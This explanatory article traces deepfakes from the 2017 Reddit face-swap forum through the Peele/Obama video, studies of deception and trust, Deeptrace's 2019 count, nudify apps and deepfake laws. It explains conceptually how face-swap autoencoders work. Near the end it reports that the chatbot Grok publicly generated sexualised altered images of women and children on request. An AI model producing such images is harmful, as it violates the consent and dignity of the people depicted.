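# Aja Romano on deepfakes, synthetic media and trust online

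## The Reddit face-swap videos of 2018 and Romano's first warning

A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording in which machine learning makes a real person seem to do or say something they never did. The word comes from the username "deepfakes", used by someone who posted pornographic videos on the discussion site Reddit in late 2017. These first deepfakes were face swaps, with the faces of famous actresses in place of the performers' own. Synthetic media is a wider term for any image, sound, video or text that software generates or alters, whether or not anyone means to deceive with it. Within a few months, reporters were disagreeing about whether people should fear the abuse of the women in the videos or a future in which nobody could trust a recording of a politician. Aja Romano covered the story that winter for the American news site Vox.

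Romano came to deepfakes from fan culture. According to their National Observer contributor page, *Aja Romano*, they started in local news, spent years as a theatre reviewer and freelancer, and joined the Daily Dot, a news site about life online, in 2012. There they were among the first journalists to cover Gamergate, the 2014 harassment campaign against women in the video game world. In 2016 they moved to Vox, where they cover internet culture and what the same page calls "the ethics of culture". Their Daily Dot author page, also titled *Aja Romano*, lists Harry Potter, anime and Tumblr among their subjects, and Leviosa, a 2016 convention, introduced them as a longtime member of fandom. A reporter with that history is likely to look at the forum before the software, asking who posts there, what the regulars think is normal, and whether anyone asked the women for permission. A technology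 reporter might start with the algorithm, and a security reporter with how a hostile government could use it.

### A hobby forum and its program

The user "deepfakes" opened the Reddit forum r/deepfakes on 2 November 2017. According to Know Your Meme, he said he made the swaps with Keras and TensorFlow, two free machine-learning libraries. Samantha Cole, a reporter at Vice's technology site, Motherboard, came across him in a part of Reddit where people edited actresses' faces onto still photographs of porn performers. Her report of 11 December was the first in-depth article on the videos.

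Cole later described their brief exchange in an essay for Vice. He would talk to Cole only by direct message. "I'm just a programmer who has an interest in machine learning," he wrote. Cole asked whether someone might use his hobby to hurt people. He answered that any technology can do harm, and that he saw nothing bad in more average people taking up machine learning research. He stopped replying after the videos went viral.

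On 8 January 2018 another Reddit account announced FakeApp, a free desktop program that let people who could not code swap faces in videos. *Deepfakes* (Spivak, 2019), a law review article on what victims can do in court, credits the program and its beginner's instructions with much of the spread. By Cole's second report, on 24 January, the forum had more than 15,000 subscribers. *Deepfakes Are Disappearing From Parts of the Web* (Farokhmanesh, 2018) puts it at over 90,000 users when Reddit closed it two weeks later. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but most of the forum's growth clearly came after the press had found it.

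Forum members also made videos that weren't pornographic, putting Nicolas Cage's face on Indiana Jones, on Lois Lane, and on the comedian Andy Samberg in a sketch where Samberg was already playing Cage. But the pornography got worse, spreading from film stars to private people. Vice reported that some users posted videos of their high school girlfriends. Others discussed gathering pictures of people they knew from Facebook and Instagram. "It's definitely possible, if you have enough images of someone," Cole said in an interview that KQED carried.

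### How a face swap works

The program needs many pictures of person A, whose face should appear in the finished video, and person B, who is already in the video. It first finds the face in each picture, crops it, and lines up the eyes and mouth.

Then comes training. One neural network, the encoder, squeezes each cropped face into a short list of numbers, called a code. A second network, a decoder, tries to rebuild the picture from the code alone. The two people share a single encoder, but each has a separate decoder. Write *E* for the encoder and *D*<sub>A</sub> and *D*<sub>B</sub> for the decoders. Training adjusts all three networks, over and over, to shrink two errors:

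- for each picture *x* of A, the difference between *x* and *D*<sub>A</sub>(*E*(*x*));
- for each picture *y* of B, the difference between *y* and *D*<sub>B</sub>(*E*(*y*)).

Nobody defines a smile for the program. The code is too short to hold a whole picture, and one encoder supplies both decoders, so the code tends to carry what changes from picture to picture in both sets, such as the tilt of the head, the opening of the mouth and the direction of the light. A's decoder draws only A, so it can store the features that stay the same, like the shape of A's nose.

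To swap the faces, the program encodes a frame *y* of B from the video, then decodes it with A's decoder instead of B's. The result, *D*<sub>A</sub>(*E*(*y*)), is A's face with B's expression. The program pastes this over B's face, blends the edges, and repeats the process for each frame. B's body and movements stay the same.

(Spivak gives a different account, in which deepfakes come from generative adversarial networks. In that design one network invents pictures while another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. Later face-swap programs did add a judging network of this kind. The basic method has no judge. It only compares each rebuilt face with the original picture.)

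None of this guarantees a clean split between expression and identity. If A's pictures never show her in profile, A's decoder hasn't been trained to draw a profile, and its output will smear when B turns away. That is one reason estimates of the number of pictures needed vary so much. In 2018, Cole wrote that it took hundreds of images of a face. Six years later, 404 Media's *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet* said that thousands had been needed, along with powerful hardware and a lot of time and patience. Variety probably mattered as much as the total. The need for variety also helps explain why actresses were the first targets, since years of film and publicity already showed their faces from many angles.

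FakeApp removed the need for programming, but users still needed a computer with a good graphics processor and, in Cole's phrase, "a high tolerance for failure". The forum made up for a lot of this, because regulars walked newcomers through each problem and posted their own botched videos so that others could learn from them.

Cole watched hours of the results, mostly silent clips a few seconds long. With enough data and training time they were fairly believable, especially at low resolution, where there was less detail to get wrong. When they failed, it was obvious, because faces blurred and twisted or slid about like masks on somebody else's head. Anyone who studied a clip from early 2018 at full size had a decent chance of spotting the fake, much better than someone scrolling past a small looping version.

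### The bans, and what Romano reported

Sites began removing the videos before any had announced a rule against them. In late January, users noticed that their uploads were disappearing from Gfycat, a host for short looping clips, and Gizmodo reported that Reddit had begun deleting material too. Some users suspected copyright complaints, but others pointed out that videos of little-known Japanese performers had also been removed, which made that explanation odd. Gfycat's terms of service did not directly prohibit fake pornography, so the company relied on its right to remove anything it found objectionable. "We find this content objectionable and are actively removing it," a representative told Dazed.

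The chat service Discord, the pornography site Pornhub and Twitter had all taken a position before Reddit acted, and Farokhmanesh called Reddit "late to the party". Reddit changed its rules and closed r/deepfakes on 7 February, saying the forum had broken its policy against "involuntary pornography". DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* (2018) dates the closure to 8 February.

Romano covered the decision for Vox on 8 February, under the headline "Reddit Finally Bans its Forum for Creepy Fake Celebrity Porn". Spivak relies on the article for the terms of the ban. Reddit had updated two site-wide rules, on involuntary pornography and on sexual or suggestive content involving minors. The first covered revenge porn, leaked private nudes and any sexualised image apparently made or posted without the subject's permission, "including depictions that have been faked".

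The rule that Romano reported forbids making or posting such images without permission, even if they are labelled as fake. Under this rule, the makers could not defend their videos by arguing that the forum's name identified them as fakes and that nobody was fooled.

A face swap has two subjects, the woman whose face appears and the performer whose body does, and "the subject's permission" does not specify whether both must agree.

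Romano is also credited, though this is unconfirmed, with a Vox piece from the same winter titled "Why Reddit's face-swapping celebrity porn craze is a harbinger of dystopia", which would be the first proper warning. The title predicts that the Reddit videos were an early sign of something worse and more general, but it doesn't specify what the dystopia would consist of or who would suffer most in it. Editors often write headlines, so it would be a mistake to attribute a whole theory of deepfakes to Romano based on this one.

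The bans scattered the makers but did not stop them. In April 2018 a BuzzFeed News reporter found Pornhub still full of the videos it had prohibited, and called the violations "especially flagrant". Other makers moved to Voat, a Reddit imitator whose operators took pride in hosting what Reddit would not, or to mrdeepfakes.com, a new site that hosted only these videos. In *Reading out of context*, a study of both communities, Popova counted about 2,000 videos on mrdeepfakes.com, with a handful added each day. Viewers could request a video and send its maker bitcoin. The site stayed open until May 2025.

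### Cole's case about women's bodies

Cole's essay, "Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies—We Can't Forget That", appeared in June 2018. She had found the first maker among men who had been pasting actresses' faces onto porn performers by hand for years before machine learning gave them a better tool. On the forums, she wrote, they discussed real women as datasets and training times, and traded technical tips without asking about consent. She traced this to parts of the internet where men's sense of entitlement to women's bodies goes unchallenged. She therefore criticized major outlets for going "straight past sex and consent" to imaginary videos of Donald Trump launching nuclear weapons.

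Romano counted both the performers and the women whose faces appeared as victims, a question Reddit's rule had left open. Neither group had agreed to the face swaps. Romano showed an early deepfake to one performer, who objected that people were stealing and abusing the work of those who make a living in porn.

Her charge against the press is partly fair. The Mary Sue's *Reddit Bans Deepfake Pornography, Which Superimposes Famous Faces Onto Bodies* opens with the claim that the technology has "even more far-reaching ramifications" than the pornography, and mentions consent only afterward. But Cole's own employer had made the same leap in January, when a VICE article listed political speeches among the things people could now fake. Quiplash (2018) quoted that article on the forum MetaFilter in *AI-Generated Fake/Revenge Porn is Becoming Increasingly Easy to Do*. *Whose dystopia is it anyway?*,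 a later study of coverage around the world, also found that journalists present deepfakes as a means of harassing women as well as a threat to a shared sense of reality.

Alan Zucconi, a developer who wrote a FakeApp tutorial, did not think the technology deserved the blame. Benjamin van Loon quotes him in Loyola University Chicago's *The Ethics of Digital Face-Swapping* (2019) as calling the technique "per se, neutral", a tool like a knife. Burkell and Gosse (2019), in *Nothing new here*, grant that the basic technology has no misogyny in it, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that if the harm comes from the setting in which people use the tool, that setting needs attention.

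This seems to me-too narrow a gap with Cole to count as a refutation.

Burkell and Gosse reject the idea that the software is sexist in itself, and Cole's evidence is about the men who used it. But Cole goes too far on motive. The title of her essay is a claim about why deepfakes exist, and the only maker she quotes on his reasons said he was a programmer curious about machine learning. The free libraries he used came from people with other purposes. Her reporting does establish that the first popular use of the technique was to put women into sex scenes without asking them.

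Popova, drawing on the study of fan communities, reads the forums more sympathetically. Fans have long written erotic fiction about celebrities and edited their faces onto other bodies, often with elaborate signals that the result is a fantasy. Popova finds that deepfake makers also work in small groups and try to keep their videos there, and that they show little interest in the private person behind the star. The last finding is consistent with Cole's view that the makers saw women as interchangeable parts. Popova also sets aside whether the celebrities are right to feel violated, the question Cole cares about most.

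The videos did not stay contained. Spivak recounts that the site CelebJihad presented a deepfake of Emma Watson in the shower as a genuine video from a private collection. Cole spoke to a lesser-known YouTube celebrity who learned that she was in a deepfake when her middle-school-age viewers came across the videos and asked whether it was really her. She was close to tears as she told Cole about it.

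Those children were at least unsure, but many viewers knew the videos were fake. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023) argues that face-swapped pornography was not convincing anyone that actresses had filmed sex scenes. That would be a serious objection to the political fears of 2018, because a fake speech works only if somebody believes it. It weakens Cole's argument and the rule Romano reported much less, since a woman can object to a video of herself even if every viewer knows it is false. By the time Cole's essay came out, the press also had a political example, a simulated Barack Obama released that April.

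## The simulated Obama video of April 2018

On 17 April 2018 BuzzFeed, an American news and entertainment site, posted a video of just over a minute on YouTube under the title "You Won't Believe What Obama Says In This Video!" In it, Barack Obama sits near an American flag in a room like the Oval Office and warns that enemies can now make it look as though anyone is saying anything. As examples, he says that Killmonger, the villain of the film *Black Panther*, was right, that Ben Carson, Trump's housing secretary, is "in the sunken place", a hypnotic prison in the horror film *Get Out*, and that "President Trump is a total and complete dipshit".

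About 35 seconds in, the simulated Obama says he would never say these things, at least not in a public address, but someone like Jordan Peele would. The screen then splits to show Peele, the comedian who directed *Get Out*, speaking in time with Obama's lips. Peele had often played Obama on the sketch show *Key & Peele*. Still in Obama's voice, he asks viewers to be "more vigilant with what we trust from the internet", says their choices may decide whether society survives or becomes a dystopia, and ends with "stay woke". Bustle reported that BuzzFeed also released a short guide to spotting deepfakes.

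The fullest account of the project comes from BuzzFeed News, the company's own newsroom. Peele and Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive and Peele's brother-in-law, had been talking about new technology and the loss of a shared reality. Peretti had seen a clip by a man who put his wife's face on Anne Hathaway's body in a talk-show interview. He thought people had grown warier of written hoaxes, like the story that the pope had endorsed Trump, but would still assume a video was real. Two months before the video, the newsroom had interviewed Aviv Ovadya, a technologist who had predicted the spread of misinformation during the 2016 election. Its report on his fears included the term "reality apathy", for when people stop trying to work out what is true.

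BuzzFeed News barely mentioned pornography. It introduced FakeApp as the software used to put Nicolas Cage into films he never made. It said only that such tools "could" produce fake celebrity pornography, although Reddit had closed a forum full of it in February. Samantha Cole's complaint that the press was giving too little attention to the women in such videos applies well to this article.

### How BuzzFeed made it

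Accounts differ on who did the work. ACMI's *Jordan Peele's fake news PSA with Barack Obama*, a catalogue entry at an Australian museum of screen culture, credits Peele's production company, Monkeypaw. So does The New Daily's *Barack Obama issues warning in creepy, foul-mouthed 'public address'* (2018). BuzzFeed News names one of BuzzFeed's own video producers, Jared Sosa, and describes what he did at each stage. It is the better source here. (The museum entry also turns the joke about a comic-book villain into an opinion on the history of the Black Panthers.)

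Sosa had footage of Obama giving a speech and footage of Peele performing the script. He worked in this order:

1. In Adobe After Effects, a widely used visual effects program, he pasted Peele's mouth over Obama's.
2. He replaced Obama's jawline with one that moved along with Peele's mouth.
3. He ran the result through FakeApp to smooth and refine it.

If a decoder trained only on Obama receives a frame of him with another man's mouth pasted on, it will draw a complete Obama face, keeping the position of the lips but losing most of the join. This is probably how the face-swapping program smoothed the footage, though BuzzFeed News does not explain it. The Quint's description of the step as replacing Peele's mouth with Obama's is consistent with this explanation.

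The last stage took "more than 56 hours of automatic processing", according to BuzzFeed. Bustle also gives the figure as rendering time, though people sometimes mistake it for the length of the sample recordings. The Quint reports that FakeApp ran for 12 hours, which may refer to one run out of several.

The voice was Peele's impression, not the product of software, and much of the illusion depended on it. Computer scientists at the University of Washington had gone further in one respect the year before, with a program that turned a sound recording directly into a lip-synced video of Obama, whereas Sosa needed a real mouth to copy. He told BuzzFeed News that this kind of work still required "a good deal of human intervention", though he expected it to get much better.

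The video was decent but not perfect. Gizmodo Australia noticed hitches in the picture, something wrong around the mouth, and stiff, repetitive hand gestures. Its writer still thought the video might fool somebody who was half watching while making breakfast. In *The Information Apocalypse Is Already Here, And Reality Is Losing* (2020), BuzzFeed News described the video as a demonstration of "just how easy it is" to spread convincing disinformation. The video did spread easily, with more than 4.8 million views by September according to Fortune's *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018), but making it took a professional editor, a famous mimic and more than two days of computing.

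### Romano and the "double-edged warning"

Romano is credited with the Vox article "Jordan Peele's simulated Obama PSA is a double-edged warning against fake news", though, as with the "harbinger of dystopia" piece, the attribution is unconfirmed. The article about the PSA, or public service announcement, is dated 18 April 2018, the day after the video's release. If the title reflects Romano's view, they had doubts about the video almost immediately, while much of the press was repeating its warning. The title alone doesn't explain how the warning was double-edged, or whether the doubts were Romano's own or came from someone they quoted.

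Romano's Vox colleague Resnick (2018) left firmer evidence of Romano's part in the coverage. In *Deepfakes and Fake Media are Coming for our Memories*, he began with pornography and credited Romano with explaining how the technique was spreading there. He then turned to Peele's video and told readers that BuzzFeed had used the same tool. Vox readers therefore read about the actresses before the fake president, the reverse of BuzzFeed's emphasis.

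Whatever Romano meant, a warning like Peele's could do harm in at least two ways. Someone could cut off the second half and share the rest as genuine, or the warning could lead viewers to doubt real videos along with fake ones. Researchers have since tested both possibilities in experiments, using Peele's video for the first.

### The video without its ending

In the same month, a clip of two men on a motorbike snatching a child from a street cricket game spread on WhatsApp in India. It came from a Pakistani child-safety film in which one of the riders gets off the bike and holds up a sign warning viewers to look after their children. Someone had removed the warning, and the clip set off eight weeks of mob violence that killed at least nine people.

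Vaccari and Chadwick, two professors of political communication at Loughborough University, had this case in mind when they cut up the Obama video for an experiment published in 2020. They recruited 2,005 people in Britain through a polling company's online panel and randomly assigned each to one of three versions. One group saw only the four seconds in which "Obama" insults Trump. Another saw the first 26 seconds, which end with the insult. The third saw the full video, including Peele. The researchers then asked everyone whether Obama had ever called Trump a "dipshit".

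| Version | Viewers | "Yes" | "Don't know" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, insult only | 653 | 14.9% | 35.1% | 50.0% |
| 26 seconds, no reveal | 683 | 16.4% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
| Full video with Peele | 669 | 16.9% | 27.5% | 55.6% |

Vaccari and Chadwick counted a "yes" as deception and a "don't know" as uncertainty. Cutting Peele out of the video did not increase deception. "Yes" answers were slightly more common among people who had watched the reveal, though the difference is well within chance. Uncertainty, however, changed by about eight or nine percentage points.

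Oddly, one in six people who watched Peele explain the trick still answered "yes", perhaps because of the question's wording. The question was whether Obama had *ever* used the word, so some people may have been guessing about what he said in private. Vaccari and Chadwick make this point about the "don't know" answers, and it seems to apply at least as well to the "yes" answers. The study also had no group that answered without watching anything, so nobody knows how many Britons would have said "yes" anyway, and the video did not necessarily fool all of the 16% who gave that answer overall.

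Obama was also unlikely to say such an insult in public, and the 26-second version opens with a hint that the video might be fake. A more believable lie without that hint, or a fake made with 2026 software, might have deceived more people. The experiment is good evidence that this fake deceived few people, but weaker evidence about political deepfakes in general.

### The effect on trust

The best-known finding of the study is that deepfakes lower trust in news on social media. The route is indirect. Seeing a cropped version made people more likely to answer "don't know", by 8.5 percentage points. People who answered "don't know" then reported less trust, by 0.175 of a step on a scale running from "not at all" to "a great deal", after the researchers allowed for how much trust they had reported before watching. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect:

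0.085 × (−0.175) ≈ −0.015

The drop in trust that went through uncertainty is very unlikely to be chance, but it is tiny, less than a fiftieth of one step on a four-step scale. The rest of the cropped videos' effect on trust was +0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero. Together they make an overall drop of about a hundredth of a step, which would be barely noticeable in a comparison of the groups' average trust.

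Another difficulty is that the study randomly assigned the videos but not people's uncertainty. People who said "don't know" could differ from the others in some way that also made them less trusting after a strange video. Vaccari and Chadwick checked the most obvious possibility and found no link between uncertainty and how trusting people had been beforehand. This reduces the concern but cannot exclude every other difference.

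In their summary for the *Washington Post*, Vaccari and Chadwick described a spiral in which uncertainty leads to distrust, distrust to cynicism, and cynicism to careless sharing. They had measured only the first link, over a few minutes, with one video. The headline was about videos that "erode trust in all news media", but their survey covered only trust in news on social media. Chadwick (2020), in *New article*, complained that the newspaper's editors had changed the headline just before publication without asking, and advised people to ignore it because it "somewhat misrepresents our findings".

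The results are mildly encouraging for Peele and Peretti. People who saw the whole video were less confused about it than people who saw a fragment. But this shows only that the second half cleared up confusion created by the first, not how the same viewers would respond when they next see a genuine video of a politician.

### Warnings and genuine videos

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested that problem more directly in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. They name the Peele video, which had passed 8.4 million YouTube views by then, as an example of the well-meant warnings that worried them. They also searched Google News for coverage of deepfakes on five popular American news sites in March 2021. Of the 11,700 articles it returned, 62.5% contained words like "threat", "danger" or "worried", but these figures are rough because the search picked up many irrelevant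 articles.

Their first experiment, in 2020, had about 1,400 American participants. An actor posed as a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Half the participants saw the real recording. The others saw a face-swapped version, which the researchers made by training a model on a second recording of the same actor. Half of each group read a short warning above the video that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. Participants then rated how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 to +3.

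The warning raised suspicion of the fake by 0.5 points and suspicion of the genuine video by 0.73. A useful warning should widen the gap between the two ratings, but this one, if anything, narrowed it by about 0.23 points, a difference small enough to be chance. People who read the warning became more suspicious of both videos without getting any better at telling them apart.

An invented politician is easy to doubt because nobody knows what he believes, so Ternovski and colleagues used a real one in their second experiment. They chose footage from a 2002 debate in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position for a Republican and one that few people remembered. Among the 1,925 participants who knew Romney's party, 24.2% of those not given the warning agreed that this genuine clip was a deepfake, compared with 34.6% of those given it.

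The doubt also affected what people believed about Romney's record. When the researchers asked whether he had ever supported women's access to abortion, the share answering "true" was 14.1 percentage points lower among people who had read the warning. This is more worrying than a shift on a suspicion scale, because these people had just watched the evidence and came away knowing less about Romney than people who had watched it without a warning.

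It is harder to say how much of this applies to Peele's video. The researchers put the warning directly above the clip, and they don't know how quickly the doubt fades. Someone who watches Peele's video a few days before a debate may react quite differently. The researchers also chose the Romney clip because it was surprising, and it is reasonable to become more suspicious of a surprising video after learning that good fakes exist. Ternovski and colleagues caution against concluding that all information about deepfakes will make people doubt real videos. They tested the kind of alarming warning that appears in headlines. Other researchers have found that training people to recognize fakes can help somewhat in some settings.

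Peele's video contains both kinds of message. It gives a general instruction to be more vigilant about the internet, which is close to the warning that backfired. Its split screen is more specific because it shows exactly which footage is false and who is speaking. BuzzFeed's guide to spotting fakes was closer to training. A study could usefully test the three separately by showing viewers a genuine political video a few days later.

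So the evidence is better for the second way a warning can do harm than for the first. Cropping the video caused some confusion but no measurable increase in false belief, while a general warning made people reject true footage in two experiments. A general warning also makes it easier for politicians to dismiss real recordings of themselves, a problem researchers call the liar's dividend.

More recent work hasn't made political deepfakes look much more persuasive. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate*, write that there is still little evidence on how common or persuasive political deepfakes are. They suggest that such videos may cause distrust and confusion but may be no more credible than false stories in plain text. This is an assessment of the field, not a repeat of either experiment. It agrees with an earlier study by Barari,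 Lucas and Munger, cited by Ternovski and colleagues, in which deepfakes misled people about as much as written misinformation did.

If that is right, Peretti was probably wrong about video in 2018. He thought it was more dangerous than text because people assume that video doesn't lie. But when a well-known person appears to say something wildly out of character, viewers can also compare it with the person's past behavior.

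### Was the alarm overdone?

*Jordan Peele's 'Fake Obama'*, a short 2018 piece in the American libertarian magazine Reason, argued against the panic. It said that people have always manipulated images, and that Motherboard and others had "hyperventilated" over talk of society-changing effects. The magazine preferred to let people filter what they see for themselves, and welcomed the fact that more of them could now take words and images out of their original context and reuse them.

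The experiments mostly support *Reason*'s position on the fear of mass deception. A widely shared fake video of a former president persuaded at most about a sixth of the people who saw it, and perhaps far fewer. The research on warnings supports the magazine even more strongly, since it suggests that alarmed coverage can itself do harm. Newspapers that tell readers they can no longer believe their eyes may be contributing to the loss of trust.

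The experiments offer less support for the idea that people can do the filtering. Participants in the essential-oils study couldn't tell the real video from the face-swapped one, with or without a warning. They could only become more or less suspicious of everything. Readers may do better if they judge a video by its source or by whether other outlets confirm it, but then they are relying partly on institutions.

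Faked images have a long history, but FakeApp had already let patient amateurs make the rougher kind. Retouching a photograph in a darkroom took skill, and so did Sosa's video. Whether the change matters depends on what those amateurs make. *Reason*, which looked at a joke about a president, called the new freedom to detach images from their time and place "incredibly liberating". The men on r/deepfakes had used the same freedom to make fakes of women who never agreed to it.

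## The 2019 count of deepfakes and the abuse of women

In September 2019 Deeptrace, a cybersecurity company in Amsterdam, published a count of deepfakes that people still quote. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) reported 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 seven months earlier, and classed 96% of them as pornographic. Four websites that hosted only deepfake pornography had logged more than 134 million views.

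Romano's article is probably "Deepfakes are a real political threat. For now, though, they're mainly used to degrade women" (Vox, 7 October 2019), though neither the byline nor the date is confirmed. The headline makes a more definite claim than the "harbinger of dystopia" of 2018: political deception is a real danger, but the abuse of women is already happening.

"For now" suggests that politics would catch up. A Quartz essay from the same year argued this explicitly, calling women "the first target for attacks that go on to warp the broader system". This argument may persuade readers who would otherwise dismiss pornography, but it treats the women partly as an early warning for everyone else. Vox's *The most urgent threat of deepfakes isn’t politics. It’s porn*, which has no known connection to Romano, focuses on the women without that justification. It covers the actor Kristen Bell, who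 learned from her husband that pornographic deepfakes of her existed, and Noelle Martin, an Australian law graduate. Someone had used photos Martin shared on social media to make fake nude pictures of her, then deepfake videos.

Fortune (2019) said business leaders should note that 2% of the YouTube deepfakes showed corporate figures. According to Vice, Deeptrace's YouTube sample held fewer than 500 videos, so that 2% is about ten clips at most, and most of them were jokes.

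### How Deeptrace found the videos

The researchers searched in June and July 2019. On the ten most visited mainstream pornography sites, they typed "deepfake" into the search box and recorded the number of results, which came to 802. They found specialised sites through Google and links on deepfake forums, and these sites held another 13,254 videos. A search for "deepfake" on YouTube mostly brings up videos *about* deepfakes, so they instead counted the videos on channels that mainly published deepfakes. They added what they found on three smaller hosts and checked each of these videos by hand.

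The famous percentage follows from those totals:

(13,254 + 802) / 14,678 ≈ 0.958

That leaves 622 videos of every other kind.

To learn who was in the videos, the team examined five of the largest specialised sites and 14 YouTube channels. Software copied the titles and picked out people's names, and the researchers looked up the names in Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's sex, nationality and profession.

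| | Five pornography sites | 14 YouTube channels |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 7,144 | under 500 |
| Women | 100% | 39% |
| Men | 0% | 61% |
| Entertainers | 99% | 81% |
| Politicians | 0% | 12% |

A quarter of the people in the pornographic videos were South Korean pop singers, although Deeptrace had searched only the English-speaking internet.

### How far to trust the 96%

Deeptrace mostly found videos whose makers called them deepfakes. A fake speech that had fooled people wouldn't have "deepfake" in its title, and neither would a fake that someone made to humiliate a particular woman and shared privately.

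*Defamation in the time of Deepfakes* (George, 2024) describes how Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, was targeted with such a fake in April 2018. Ayyub had been campaigning for justice after the rape and murder of an eight-year-old girl, and had criticised the governing party's support for the accused. Then a pornographic video with her face in it spread through WhatsApp and Twitter, where people shared it tens of thousands of times. Strangers messaged her to ask her rates for sex. She went to hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations, and afterwards began to censor herself. Deeptrace's scheme would class the video as pornographic, yet it quietened a political journalist. Her case therefore doesn't fit the Vox headline's contrast between a political threat and the degrading of women.

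The classification is fairly reliable. Ajder and colleagues admit that two specialised sites, which they left out of the closer study, carried some videos that may not have involved AI. But even if every video outside the five sites in the table was an ordinary edit, pornography would still make up 7,946 of the remaining 8,568 videos, or 93%. Duplicates may also be a problem, since the appendix describes no step for removing videos that appeared on several sites.

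The finding that 99% of the women were entertainers is much weaker. Wikidata has entries for actresses and singers but rarely for private people, so the method was bound to miss them. *A Weapon Against Women in Politics* cites a 2019 survey of 864 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, 14.1% of whom reported that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them. The sample wasn't representative and the question also covered conventional photo editing, but the abuse was clearly reaching people who weren't famous.

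Deeptrace sold tools for detecting synthetic media, which gave it a commercial reason to present deepfakes as a fast-growing danger. It described a rise of 84% as "almost 100%", and Patrini, its chief executive, warned in the foreword about the integrity of democracies. But a detection company would have little reason to exaggerate the main finding, because visitors to a deepfake pornography site generally know the videos are fake and, as George points out, a perfect detector would do little for the women in them.

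The 96% figure from 2019 is still cited. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a British survey, gives it in the present tense, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeats it with its date. Newer counts are larger but may have the same gaps. Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, later told Discover magazine that it had found 49,081 deepfake videos. George cites a count of 244,625 pornographic deepfake videos in October 2023, and another count from that year in which 98% of deepfake videos were pornographic.

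### From actresses to classmates

Deeptrace counted videos, so its total left out DeepNude, the clearest early sign of what came next. The app, released on 23 June 2019, turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in about 30 seconds. It did not work on men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. The free version put a large watermark on the image, and the $50 version put a small one.

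Four days after the launch, Samantha Cole, who had broken the story of the first deepfakes, published a critical report on the app. The report drew so many people to the app that its servers failed. The makers withdrew it, saying that "the world is not ready for DeepNude". Three weeks later they put the business up for sale at $30,000. By then other people were repackaging the software, and two new services offered supposedly better versions from $1 a photo.

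Programs like this became known as "nudify" apps. They removed the need for hundreds of pictures and a lot of patience, which had protected most women from face swaps in 2018. A Deeptrace author later told Jezebel that easier tools meant "more everyday women being targeted". In 2023 more than 20 girls aged 11 to 17 in Almendralejo, a town in Spain, came forward as victims of fake pornographic images. George cites a 2024 survey in which nearly half of American high school students had heard of deepfakes of classmates, though the figure as George gives it isn't limited to sexual ones.

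Celebrities also remained targets. In late January 2024, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread from the forum 4chan to X, formerly Twitter, where one post passed 47 million views before it was removed. That was about a third as many views as Deeptrace had found across four websites. Microsoft changed its image generator, Designer, in response to the images.

At the turn of 2026 the abuse moved into the replies on X. Users posted requests such as "put her in a bikini" under women's photographs, and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly replied with the altered pictures. The magazine shado cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of about 190 sexualised images a minute, projected from a random sample. It also reports around 3 million victims, 23,000 of them children, over the 11 days before X tried to restrict the tool. The 3 million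 seems to be a count of images, not people, since 190 images a minute over 11 days comes to almost exactly that number, and nobody knows how many people the images showed.

At that rate, Grok took 77 minutes to produce as many images as there were videos in Deeptrace's entire count. The comparison is unfair in one way, because a still picture of a woman in a bikini is milder than a video of her having sex. But Grok's images appeared publicly under women's own posts, which rarely happened to the women depicted on r/deepfakes.

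Fear of deepfakes extends well beyond the people depicted in them. *Behind the Deepfake* found that relatively few Britons recalled seeing harmful deepfakes, but that women were significantly more likely than men to be afraid of them. The *International AI Safety Report* says that people increasingly use sexual deepfakes to abuse their partners.

### Laws that nearly fitted

In 2018, several laws came close to covering an American woman who found herself in a deepfake. Most states punished people who shared real intimate pictures without consent, but those laws tended to refer to a person's own "intimate parts" or to a person "engaged in sexual conduct", and in a face swap the body belongs to somebody else. The right of publicity covers only commercial use of a person's likeness. She could sue for emotional distress, and one court awarded $6.4 million over real images in 2018, but George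 considers such a claim unlikely to succeed on its own.

Defamation law punishes false statements, presented as true, that damage someone's reputation. A deepfake's maker could answer that a video labelled as fake presents nothing as true. George argues that this defence should fail because a realistic video seems to reveal a truth about a woman's sex life, and the label concerns only how the video was made. The argument fits Ayyub's case well but is harder to apply to a labelled video on a site full of fakes, where the viewer need not believe anything false.

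George cites other scholars who object that defamation misses the real wrong, which is the violation of consent. They seem to be right. Reddit had already made consent the test in its 2018 rule.

Even a woman with a strong claim might have no one to sue, because deepfake makers hid behind usernames and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. Roberts (2019) asked in a January Fortune article whether deepfakes needed their own law.

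That year, Virginia extended its criminal ban on nonconsensual pornography to deepfakes, and California, as Tech Brew (2019) reported, gave people the right to sue whoever made a pornographic deepfake of them. California's law avoids the argument over truth and falsehood, but the victim still has to identify the maker and pay a lawyer. By October 2024, according to George, 29 states had laws on pornographic deepfakes, six of which protected only children.

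### The Take It Down Act

George called the federal outlook "bleak" in 2024 and cited a one per cent chance that the most promising bill would pass. Congress passed a different bill, the Take It Down Act, in 2025. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them.

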